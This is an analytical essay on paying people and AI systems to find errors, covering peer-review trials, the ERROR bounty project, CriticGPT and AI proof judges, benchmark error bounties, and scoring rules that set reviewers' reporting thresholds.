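Training had a small effect. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups in the trial found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers spent about as long on a paper as untrained ones (117 minutes against 109, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*) and were more likely to recommend rejection.

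That combination could come from a change in sensitivity, if the training showed reviewers what to look for, or from a change in criterion, if it only made them more willing to object. Schroter and colleagues counted hits but not false alarms, so the trial can't show which.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later combined ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, and concluded only that training may slightly improve error detection. The BMJ trial did not test whether pay would help. Its reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, according to the original report by Schroter, Black and colleagues.

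### The ERROR project

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks science corrects its mistakes too slowly and haphazardly. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), he gives the example of a 2010 paper on national debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper influenced austerity policies in Europe for three years before Thomas Herndon exposed errors in it.

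Elson therefore started Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR) with the meta-scientist Ian Hussey and the psychologist Ruben Arslan. The project, modelled on software bug bounties, pays specialists to look for errors in highly cited papers. Elson announced it in *Nature* with *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* (2024).

According to an article by Elson, excerpted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, reviewers earn a base rate of up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors they find. Authors who let the project examine their work receive 250 francs, and a bonus if the work proves reliable, even if it contains minor errors.

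Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* describes the reviewer's pay a little differently. A reviewer who finds nothing gets a minimum of $285, and one who finds significant errors gets more than $1,000. The reviewer gets a further $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. That is about 2,500 francs, so the two accounts agree on the largest bonus. They differ on whether the basic fee depends on finding errors, which affects the reviewer's incentives.

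The project needs the authors' consent, partly because reviewers need data and code that are often not public. It doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. One reader of Andrew Gelman's blog post *The ERROR project* (2025) worried that authors might plant mistakes for a friend to find and then split the money. Elson replied that a few thousand francs would be a poor reward for hiding errors in a paper and hoping it would one day be influential enough to qualify.

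After the reviewer submits a report, the authors can respond. A third person, the recommender, reads the report and any response, then decides whether the errors are minor, moderate or major and whether the authors should seek a correction from the journal. The project then publishes these documents and the decision.

### What the reviews found

The first review appeared in May 2024, when 12 others were under way, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. By July 2025 the project had published four reviews, and Elson hoped to publish about 100 over four years. At least six are now public.

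In the first, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that compared different setups of one kind of experiment. Poldrack checked 10% of the earlier studies that the paper surveyed. He found minor errors, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction. Checking a sample is a sensible way to estimate a survey's error rate, but a reviewer paid for each mistake would have had a reason to check the other 90%.

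The only major error in the six was in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues, which linked police killings of Black people to the implicit racial prejudices of White residents. The paper measured how disproportionate the killings were by subtracting one proportion from another. According to *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)*, this method did not properly adjust for the share of Black people in each region's population.

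Measuring disproportionate killing by subtraction can mislead. Suppose that in every region Black people's share of those killed is twice their share of the population. Where they are 10% of the population, they are 20% of those killed, a difference of 10 percentage points. Where they are 30% of the population, they are 60% of those killed, a difference of 30 points. Anything that tends to be higher in regions with a larger Black population will then seem to predict disproportionate killing, although the ratio is 2 everywhere.

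In a model that dealt better with the population shares, killings had no significant relationship with scores on a test of racial prejudice. Scores on a similar test, of how strongly people associate Black people with weapons, still predicted the killings. The recommender decided that a conclusion in the paper's abstract was unsupported and advised the authors to seek a correction.

The recommender also advised a correction to a 2020 paper by Lades and colleagues on people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the errors were only moderate. The article said that its results were corrected for multiple testing, the risk that some of many statistical tests will look significant by chance, but only those in the supplement were. When the results in the article itself were also corrected, 11 of the 42 significant ones were no longer significant, but the main conclusions still held.

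*Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* also records a dispute over a few participant numbers that appeared twice. The reviewer treated them as a mistake in the data, but the authors replied that the duplicates belonged to different people. The recommender pointed out that the analysis had not treated them as different people, so it needed correcting even if the authors were right.

What counted as an error was less clear in a 2017 paper by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, who used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. Florian Pargent reran the analysis and found small slips, such as 38 predictors reported instead of 40 and 1.30% of variance explained instead of 1.34%. He also objected to some of the methods, including one that can make predictions look more accurate than they are. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* says that current best practice would handle these choices differently,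 but notes that Joel, Eastwick and Finkel had also tested their models on an independent sample, which protected the conclusions. The recommender classed all of these points as minor.

The two misreported numbers are data for ERROR, because one of the project's aims is to estimate which kinds of error occur in the literature and how often, though a reader who only wants to know whether attraction is predictable would call them nitpicks. The objections to method are harder to classify, because an adjudicator who counted every departure from current practice as an error would find errors in almost any older paper.

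The remaining two reviews found small problems. The report on a 2019 paper by Fernbach and colleagues about genetically modified food describes a few issues as probable typos, according to a reader who quotes it on Gelman's blog. The reviewer of a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues repaired the analysis code and reproduced the main results, with only rounding and reporting discrepancies remaining. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* notes that nobody could reproduce the paper's calculations a year earlier and that the paper now has working public code. If pay depended on the severity of the errors found, that reviewer would earn little more than one who found a few typos.

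### What the payments reward

ERROR has no fine for a mistaken flag, but its reviewers risk a public rebuttal from the people who know the data best. Suppose a reviewer suspects a major error that would earn the full 2,500 francs. Writing it up costs time worth 200 francs, and the reviewer would pay 800 francs to avoid a humiliating public correction. Adding the writing cost s to the earlier formula for a bounty with a penalty gives

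P ≥ (f + s)/(b + f)

which is 1,000/3,300, or 30%. Without the threat of a rebuttal, the threshold would be 200/2,500, or 8%. A reviewer who cares less about reputation, or who expects the authors not to reply, will be somewhere in between.

The project also avoids curl's main problem, because each reviewer examines one agreed paper and can't send in hundreds of low-effort reports. A bonus based on the recommender's verdict on the whole paper should also limit nitpicks. A reviewer who has found three typos would then earn nothing for a fourth, but could earn much more by persuading the recommender that one of the problems is moderate.

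The authors, by contrast, want a low rating, because they keep their bonus if the errors are minor and presumably lose it if the errors are serious. They have little reason to contest a typo but good reason to contest a higher rating, more to protect their reputation than for the money. The recommender therefore hears arguments from both sides when the classification matters most, whereas curl's security team had to argue with reporters itself.

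Reviewers receive the base fee even if they find nothing, which makes honest specialists more willing to take on papers they expect to be sound. If the fee is the same whatever the reviewer reports, it does not affect the reporting threshold. It differs from the payment for a correct rejection in the formula for the optimal criterion, because the reviewer also gets it for a hit, a false alarm or a careless miss. But if the fee rises from $285 to over $1,000 when the reviewer finds significant errors, as *Pesquisa FAPESP* reports, more than $700 of it is effectively a bounty for finding them.

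Neither arrangement distinguishes a reviewer who worked through the code and found it sound from one who skimmed the paper and missed the mistakes. Publishing the report helps somewhat, since a later reader may notice what the reviewer overlooked. Paying more for a clean verdict would also reward the reviewer who skimmed, unless the project could check that the verdict was correct.

### What ERROR cannot yet measure

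All six reviews found something, as Elson expected, because he thinks most published papers contain at least some errors. The project therefore has no papers known to be free of error that it could use to count false alarms. It could instead count how often reviewers wrongly allege major errors in papers that have none, but it would first need to know which papers those are. So far, its only evidence is the decision of the recommender, who has read the reviewer's report.

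The hit rate is also unknown. Godlee and Schroter could plant errors because the reviewers had not seen the original papers. Planting errors in the text of a highly cited article would not work, because the reviewer could compare the text with the published version. Planting them in the data or code might work.

Having two people review the same paper independently would be simpler. Suppose one finds 8 errors and the other finds 6, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer also found about half of all the errors, the paper has about 12. Together the two found 10, so they missed about 2. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both reviewers find the same conspicuous errors, as the BMJ reviewers did with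 biased randomisation.

Five of the six reports give an overall rating, and one of those ratings is major. If the five papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share with major errors would be about 1% to 72%. But the sample isn't random, because authors who have lost their data or suspect a mistake are less likely to consent, so the project will probably underestimate how common errors are.

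In *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk abstract, Elson, Hussey and colleagues also want to estimate whether paying for error detection is worth the cost. At the highest base rate, five reviews would cost 5,000 francs for the reviewers and 1,250 for the authors. With the largest bonus for the one major error, the total would be 8,750 francs, not counting smaller bonuses and the recommenders' time. That seems cheap if the error would otherwise have led to further grants for flawed research, as the abstract suggests can happen, but one case is too few for an average.

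### Authors who pay for criticism of their own work

Before ERROR, Arslan offered a bounty on his own papers. An anonymous form for reporting errors had brought him only one submission, which led to a published correction. He then set aside half of a fellowship grant to pay people who found errors. The reward depends on the type of error, with a beer for a typo (Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*), and he decides himself what counts.

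An author who judges claims against his own work loses money and some pride each time he accepts one. If reporters expect him to accept only half of their correct claims, the bounty is worth half as much to them and their reporting threshold doubles. Arslan invited the criticism, which suggests that he would judge fairly, but reporters can't know that in advance.

The Red Team Challenge, organised around a manuscript by the psychologist Nicholas Coles, gave that decision to an arbiter. The organisers paid critics for each problem they found, up to a cap.

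A cap on payments limits what the organisers spend but doesn't limit how many bad reports the arbiter has to read, as the cap on reports does in the model by Laszka and colleagues. Suppose a critic can earn $100 for each accepted problem, up to $1,000, and has a list of 30 doubts. If rejected reports cost nothing, the critic can start with the strongest doubt and work down the list until the arbiter has accepted ten. The cap also affects the best critics most, because someone who could find 15 real problems has no financial reason to report the last five.

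Even with a fair arbiter, a test on a single manuscript shows only what share of the critics' reports were confirmed. A high share could mean that the critics were careful or that the draft had many errors. Giving the same critics a second manuscript that specialists had already checked thoroughly would help to distinguish these explanations, because most of their complaints about it would be false alarms or nitpicks.

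## Paying people to find errors in AI output

ERROR's reviewers can take their doubts to a paper's authors, who know why they made each choice, but a reviewer who questions an AI model only gets more AI output to check.

### Fluent mistakes

AI models tend to present wrong answers as confidently as right ones. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for competition mathematics problems, and recruited 13 judges, all strong former competitors, to mark the proofs correct or incorrect. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of them.

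Some of the wrong proofs look thorough. Grok 3 Mini had to prove that certain points always lie on a triangle's inscribed circle. It worked through a few specific triangles, attributed numerical mismatches to rounding, and concluded that the claim held for every acute triangle. Other proofs reversed an inequality sign partway through a long calculation. Because sound and unsound proofs look similar, a reviewer who only skims will have a low d'.

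A reviewer can learn a model's habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed to be stuck. A model may write thousands of documents, many more than a human author would, so a reviewer who learns to distrust such a citation can use that knowledge many times.

Errors are also becoming rarer as models improve. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs in the 2025 corpus. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 272 university-level problems, and experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but rarer errors should make reviewers more reluctant to flag, as rarer targets did in the searches for tools and tumours.

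A programmer can often settle a disputed bug by running the code. Only another specialist can settle a disputed error in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, and that specialist can be wrong too.

### How far expert graders agree

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs in the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently and are as likely to accept a faulty proof as to reject a sound one. But they report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

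Suppose all the disagreements arose that way, so that judges sometimes miss errors but never reject a sound proof. If a share q of the proofs is faulty and each judge misses a share m of those, two judges disagree on 2qm(1 − m) of the proofs, and each rejects q(1 − m). Setting these to 9.6% and 57% gives an m of about 8% and a q of about 62%, so the hit rate would be about 92%. The true rate is probably a little lower, because both judges may miss a subtle error, which produces no disagreement.

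The judges' instructions required them to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition, so small slips did not count. They had to reject a proof that wrongly described a step as trivial or relied on a theorem they could not quickly find online.

The rule about theorems suits school competitions, but a similar instinct causes false alarms in research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, some graders marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a result it cited existed. Across 144 pairs of grades on a scale from 0 to 3, the two graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Graders agreed less about the type of error in a failed proof than about whether it had failed, which matters if pay depends on the type of error.

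Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on over 1,300 proofs and marked the location of each error. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

None of this shows how pay affects the way experts look for errors. Dekoninck and colleagues describe how they chose, instructed and monitored their judges, but not how they paid them. Gonzalez and colleagues give the experts' qualifications and hours but no pay rule. Both groups treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so they cannot measure how often the experts missed errors or raised false alarms.

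### Bonuses for checking AI suggestions

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 88 studies in which people made decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and 41 mentioned only base pay. Researchers generally set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb. One study paid £0.50 for each correct answer. If the AI is right on 19 of 20 items, a participant paid this way earns £9.50 of a possible £10 by accepting every answer without reading it.

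In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could count both the wrong figures that workers accepted and the right ones that workers changed. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect on either.

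Some of the workers also had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Like the effort of sending a bug report, the extra work raises the reporting threshold.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptical workers detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. Being more willing to mark suggestions as wrong could alone explain this if the trusting workers had been far too ready to accept them, but the sceptics may also have read more carefully.

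A client can also change which output reviewers check and what information they see, rather than their pay. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked online raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences and a typical rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing the raters search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

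Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, even the search results stopped helping.

Bonuses for correct final answers give workers less reason to check AI output as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share p of items, and a careful check takes $2 worth of the worker's time and corrects 80% of the errors. If the client pays a bonus b for each correct final answer, checking an item adds 0.8 × p × b to the worker's expected pay. This covers the $2 only if b is at least 2.5/p dollars, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

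The proposed remedy is to plant errors in a fixed share of the items and pay the bonus only when the worker corrects a planted error. If 10% of the items contain planted errors, checking adds 0.8 × 0.1 × b to the worker's expected pay per item, however rare the AI's own mistakes are.

| Share of items the AI gets wrong | Bonus needed per correct answer | Average bonus paid per item | Bonus needed per planted error corrected | Average bonus paid per item |
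|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.50 | $12.00 | $25 | $2 |
| 5% | $50 | $49.50 | $25 | $2 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $499.50 | $25 | $2 |

The planted errors have to resemble natural ones, or workers will learn to look only for the fakes. The client can alter a correct AI answer or reuse an old mistake that people have already corrected. But the theory covers only workers' effort, not their criterion, which is how readily they judge an answer to be wrong. Because the bonus is available only when the displayed answer is wrong, a worker in doubt loses nothing by changing a correct answer.

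### Training a model to find faults

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. Both models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it counted real finds, nitpicks and invented problems separately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

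Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick and whether it contained a fake problem. They agreed much more on the planted bug question than on the others.

Human contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, wrote some of the critiques and spent about 50 minutes on each. McAleese and colleagues say they paid these reviewers but give no rate and mention no bonus for finding bugs or deduction for inventing them.

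CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also raised far more nitpicks and nonexistent problems. The contractors made fewer comments, so they probably had a stricter criterion for reporting a bug. The gap in bugs caught may therefore overstate how much better the model was at telling bugs from sound code.

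The researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug and more likely to contain something spurious. They could control this balance without retraining the model. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + λ × number of comments

A second model, trained to predict the contractors' ratings, produced the quality score, and the researchers chose λ. A higher λ favours longer critiques, so it acts like a payment for every flag, including false ones.

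For example, suppose a true and useful comment adds 0.5 to the quality score and a spurious one subtracts 1. A comment that has a probability P of being true then improves the total when 0.5 × P − (1 − P) + λ is above zero, which means

P > (1 − λ)/1.5

When λ is 0, the critic should include only comments that are at least 67% likely to be true. The threshold falls to 40% at λ = 0.4 and to 13% at λ = 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the threshold works the same way as a paid reviewer's. The model has the same information about the code at every setting.

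McAleese and colleagues tried four settings and traced a curve of comprehensiveness against spurious claims, much like a human reviewer's ROC curve. They did not know which point on the curve would be best for training ChatGPT. Training the critic, by contrast, could improve both measures at once. CriticGPT without the search step caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received similar amounts of training, which is a gain in sensitivity.

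Teams of contractors and CriticGPT also did better than the model's own curve. The contractors started from the model's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly filtered the model's comments. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer spurious claims, though more than critiques by contractors working alone.

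The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than the natural ones, although the usual worry is that planted errors are too easy. The contractors had hidden the planted bugs from an AI critic, whereas a person had already caught the natural ones. But CriticGPT learned to overlook some kinds of mistake that were rare among the planted bugs. Critics trained only on unaltered code still did much worse in the researchers' automated tests, probably because raters without a known bug to look for could not agree which critique was better.

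CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a person checked the report, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated flawless answers without a critic did so in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so the figures don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding faults. Critics did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to pick the working one of two solutions to a hard programming problem.

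### AI judges since CriticGPT

Researchers now use AI models to grade work that experts used to grade, and the results depend heavily on the criterion. In tests by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts rejected 32.3% of the AI-written proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick rejected 9.8%. Even if all its rejections were right, it caught only about 30% of the faulty proofs. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, also inflated average scores, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

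Other AI graders' mistakes are split more evenly between scores that are too high and too low, but are still common. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Some overrated proofs had the expected sections and lemmas but rested on a false central claim. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so such a grader could rank models well while misjudging 23% of individual proofs by more than a point.

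In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with those of experts on two sets of problems. There is reason for caution about this result, because a grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would have a perfect correlation. On individual solutions, the automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct arguments.

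Accuracy can also mislead when most of the work being judged is wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues tested AI judges on 292 proofs, 36% of them correct, so rejecting every proof would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than that, at 61.4%. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, close to the 90.4% agreement between human judges. Three of the four models that judged both their own proofs and others' did worse on their own.

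They also trained a small model as a judge, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. This is like paying a reviewer the same amount for each right verdict, so the reviewer does best to report an error when it is more than 50% likely. The judge's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on the competition problems. On undergraduate problems, it rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, which is within the margin of error. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that the model had learned how common faulty proofs were in its training set, as well as how to recognise them.

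Some AI judges now raise few false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two mathematically trained experts, both among the paper's authors, confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge objected that the proof left out a case covered in a longer human proof, but the argument was sound without it. To look for missed errors, the experts checked 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge classed as valid but different from the human version. Even if all 18 were sound, a sample that small could not rule out errors in up to 15% of the 371, about twice as many as the judge found.

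Reviewers still often report faults that don't exist when the evidence is incomplete. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), people and AI models looked for design problems in screenshots of software. The false-positive rate was 17% for Gemini, 18% for ChatGPT and between 0 and 14% for the human inspectors. The models often flagged label alignment and colours that were fine, or functions that nobody could judge from a screenshot. The human inspectors' false positives came mostly from personal taste.

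### Error hunts for AI benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, also contain errors, and developers have paid outsiders to find them. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that experts around the world submitted. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total. From more than 70,000 attempts, they sent 13,000 questions to human reviewers and released 3,000.

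A question qualified only if the leading AI models failed it, which favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models fail all of those but only 20% of the rest. Of every 100 submissions, 5 with a wrong key and 19 with a correct key qualify, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

After the release, the organisers ran a bounty for errors until 21 March 2025. They paid only for major errors that affected a question or its answer, not typos. If several people reported the same error, only the earliest report qualified. People had to report through a private form, and posting an error elsewhere led to disqualification. The terms set no amounts and guaranteed no reward, even for a severe error. The organisers would decide what to pay based on the error's severity and impact and the quality of the report.

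Someone deciding whether to report a doubtful answer therefore knew neither the bounty nor the chance of acceptance, and could not work out how confident to be before reporting it. The terms made the organisers the sole judges of validity and severity, and included no appeals procedure, but the organisers promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that qualified.

The exam had 2,500 questions in a later version of its paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The drop of 500 isn't a count of successful reports, because the organisers had also planned to clean the questions themselves and hold some back. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, then checked the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.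 Scale AI later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. Some of the gap may come from different cut-offs for calling an answer misleading.

By either count, many errors remained after the bounty. Scale AI didn't state in its announcement how many reports it received or accepted, so we can't tell from it whether people missed these errors, reported them without success or never checked those questions.

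FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI. Only 12 of its problems are public, so outsiders could not have searched the rest for errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for people to check them before publishing corrected scores. A month later it released a corrected version, whose changelog appears in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

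| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so at least 30 of the 147 problems that Epoch AI changed were not among those flagged in May. Later stages of the AI review or the human reviewers may have found them, or Epoch AI may have corrected errors that were less serious than "fatal". The changelog doesn't include the number of flags that the human reviewers rejected, so the share of flags they confirmed is unknown.

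An essay, *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, proposes paying outsiders to find errors in machine-learning papers, many of which rely on such benchmarks. Rewards would range from about $5,000 for showing that test questions had leaked into a model's training data to about $50,000 for exposing fabricated comparisons. A program can settle some claims, for example by searching the training data for the test questions. For the rest, the essay suggests a panel of three senior researchers per claim, a right of reply for authors, and publication of every dispute, including those nobody can resolve.

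## Designing a payment rule for reviewers

The bounty on Humanity's Last Exam left people to guess how sure they should be before reporting an error. A client can avoid this by choosing the minimum probability of an error that justifies a report, then setting payments so that reporting is worthwhile only at or above that probability.

### From the cost of a mistake to a penalty

Suppose a client pays a specialist $50 to examine each flag, right or wrong, and loses $250 for each error that nobody catches. Examining a flag with probability P of being right saves P × $250 on average, so it is worth doing when P is above 50/250, or 20%.

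The penalty that produces this threshold follows from the formula f/(b + f). Solved for the penalty f, with T as the desired threshold, it becomes

f = b × T/(1 − T)

With a $20 bounty and a 20% threshold, the penalty is $5. If a missed error cost the client $2,500, the threshold would be 2% and the penalty about 40 cents. The payments don't change the client's calculation because they cancel out on average at the threshold, where a 20% chance of paying $20 offsets an 80% chance of collecting $5.

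The time a reviewer spends writing up a flag discourages doubtful flags, so the client can set a lower penalty. If that time is worth $2 to the reviewer, a penalty of $2.50 is enough for a 20% threshold, and if it is worth $4, the client needs no penalty. This deterrent disappears when an AI system writes the report.

People adjust only partly to payoffs, so the formula gives a starting point, which the client can correct by counting flags on clean items. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes an experiment that used the same method, with a fixed payment for each right answer and a penalty that varied to push people towards liberal or conservative answers. The paper also suggests that people might resist an extreme threshold because they would have to give the same answer almost every time.

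### Checking only some of the flags

Examining every flag is expensive, so a client may want to check a random quarter and pay the $20 bounty on the rest unseen. With the penalty still at $5, a reviewer who files a pure guess then gets $20 three times out of four and loses $5 the fourth time, an average gain of $13.75. To bring the threshold back to 20%, the client has to raise the penalty. If a is the share of flags the client checks, the penalty must be

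f = b × [1/(a × (1 − T)) − 1]

The client could also pay nothing for unchecked flags and multiply both the bounty and the penalty for checked ones. The table shows both rules for a 20% threshold and an effective bounty of $20.

| Share of flags checked | Penalty if every unchecked flag earns $20 | Bounty and penalty if unchecked flags earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5 | $20 and $5 |
| Half | $30 | $40 and $10 |
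| A quarter | $80 | $80 and $20 |
| A tenth | $230 | $200 and $50 |

All these rules pay the same on average for a flag with a given chance of being right, but they differ in how much a single flag can cost the reviewer. With a quarter of the flags checked, one unlucky flag costs $80 under the first rule and $20 under the second, so reviewers will accept the second more readily.

Checking fewer flags weakens the reviewer's reason to read carefully if the client cannot raise the amounts. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) notes that when an instructor checks only some of the marks that students give each other, the incentive for effort falls in proportion to the chance of a check. The reviewer also mustn't know in advance which flags the client will check.

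### When the client cannot fine anyone

Many clients cannot fine reviewers. Shah and Zhou (2014) point out in *Double or Nothing* that crowdsourcing platforms let clients pay workers but not penalise them, so the least a worker can earn is zero. In the survey of software practitioners, nobody wanted a penalty.

One substitute is a fee that the client pays in advance and from which it deducts penalties. A $60 fee covers twelve rejected flags at $5 each, but it is too small for a penalty of $80. Under the rule that checks a quarter of the flags and pays for the rest, a reviewer who files one wrong guess has a 75% chance of gaining $20 and a 25% chance of losing the whole $60. The reviewer breaks even on average, so the reporting threshold drops from 20% to zero. The client should also withhold the verdicts until the review is complete, because a reviewer who knows that the fee is gone can keep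 guessing without risking any more money.

Points work much like cash rewards and fines. If a confirmed flag earns four points and a rejected flag loses one, flagging pays off on average when the chance of confirmation is above 20%. The client can convert the final total into money. Reviewers never owe anything, but one whose total is already below zero can guess without losing any money. Reputation scores replace the fine with a loss of future work, which deters only reviewers who want to return under the same name.

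Shah and Zhou found a rule that needs no fine. The client hides some questions with known answers among the others and lets the worker skip any question. The payment starts as a small sum. Each correct answer to a known question multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the confidence threshold above which the client wants the worker to answer. Skipping a known question leaves the payment unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If the worker has probability P of being right on a known question, answering it multiplies the expected payment by P/T, so answering pays more on average than skipping when P is above T. With a threshold of 50%, each right answer doubles the payment, which is why the paper is called "Double or Nothing".

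They prove that no other rule both gives workers the right threshold and pays the minimum to a worker whose attempted answers to the known questions are all wrong. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 combinations of worker and task, error rates fell, often by half or more, at the same cost or less. Some of that fall presumably came from workers skipping questions they would otherwise have guessed. The rule was designed to have this effect, which reflects a change in the workers' criterion for answering rather than in their skill.

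The rule suits high thresholds better than low ones. With a 20% threshold, each planted error found would multiply the payment by five, and flagging one clean item would reduce it to zero. Suppose a reviewer is confident of having earned $25 and 30% sure that another step is wrong. Flagging that step would raise the average payment to $37.50 but carry a 70% chance of earning nothing, so most people would probably keep the $25.

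### Paying for stated confidence

The client can ask the reviewer how likely each flag is to be right instead of steering them towards one threshold. The client can then pay for the answers using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they really believe.

The best known is the Brier or quadratic score. If r is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the flag turns out to be right and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

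1 − (o − r)²

Suppose the client pays $20 times this score, and a reviewer thinks a flag has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Pay if the flag is right | Pay if it is wrong | Average pay for this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.80 | $19.80 | $15.00 |
| 30% | $10.20 | $18.20 | $15.80 |
| 60% | $16.80 | $12.80 | $14.00 |
| 90% | $19.80 | $3.80 | $8.60 |

Reviewers earn the most on average by reporting their true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the expected loss from a misstatement under this rule is the squared distance between the stated and the true belief. Here, overstating by 60 points costs a reviewer $7.20 on average, while overstating by 10 points costs only 20 cents.

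The plain Brier score also pays far too well for saying nothing. In the 40-step document with two errors, a reviewer who states 5% for every step without reading any earns about $19 a step, or $762 in all. The client can avoid this by subtracting what a stated confidence of exactly 20% would have earned, and accepting only flags with a confidence of 20% or more. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that adding or subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome leaves the best answer unchanged. With amounts scaled so that a certain and correct flag earns $20, the payments are:

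| Stated confidence | Pay if the flag is right | Pay if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $4.69 | −$1.56 |
| 50% | $12.19 | −$6.56 |
| 80% | $18.75 | −$18.75 |
| 100% | $20.00 | −$30.00 |

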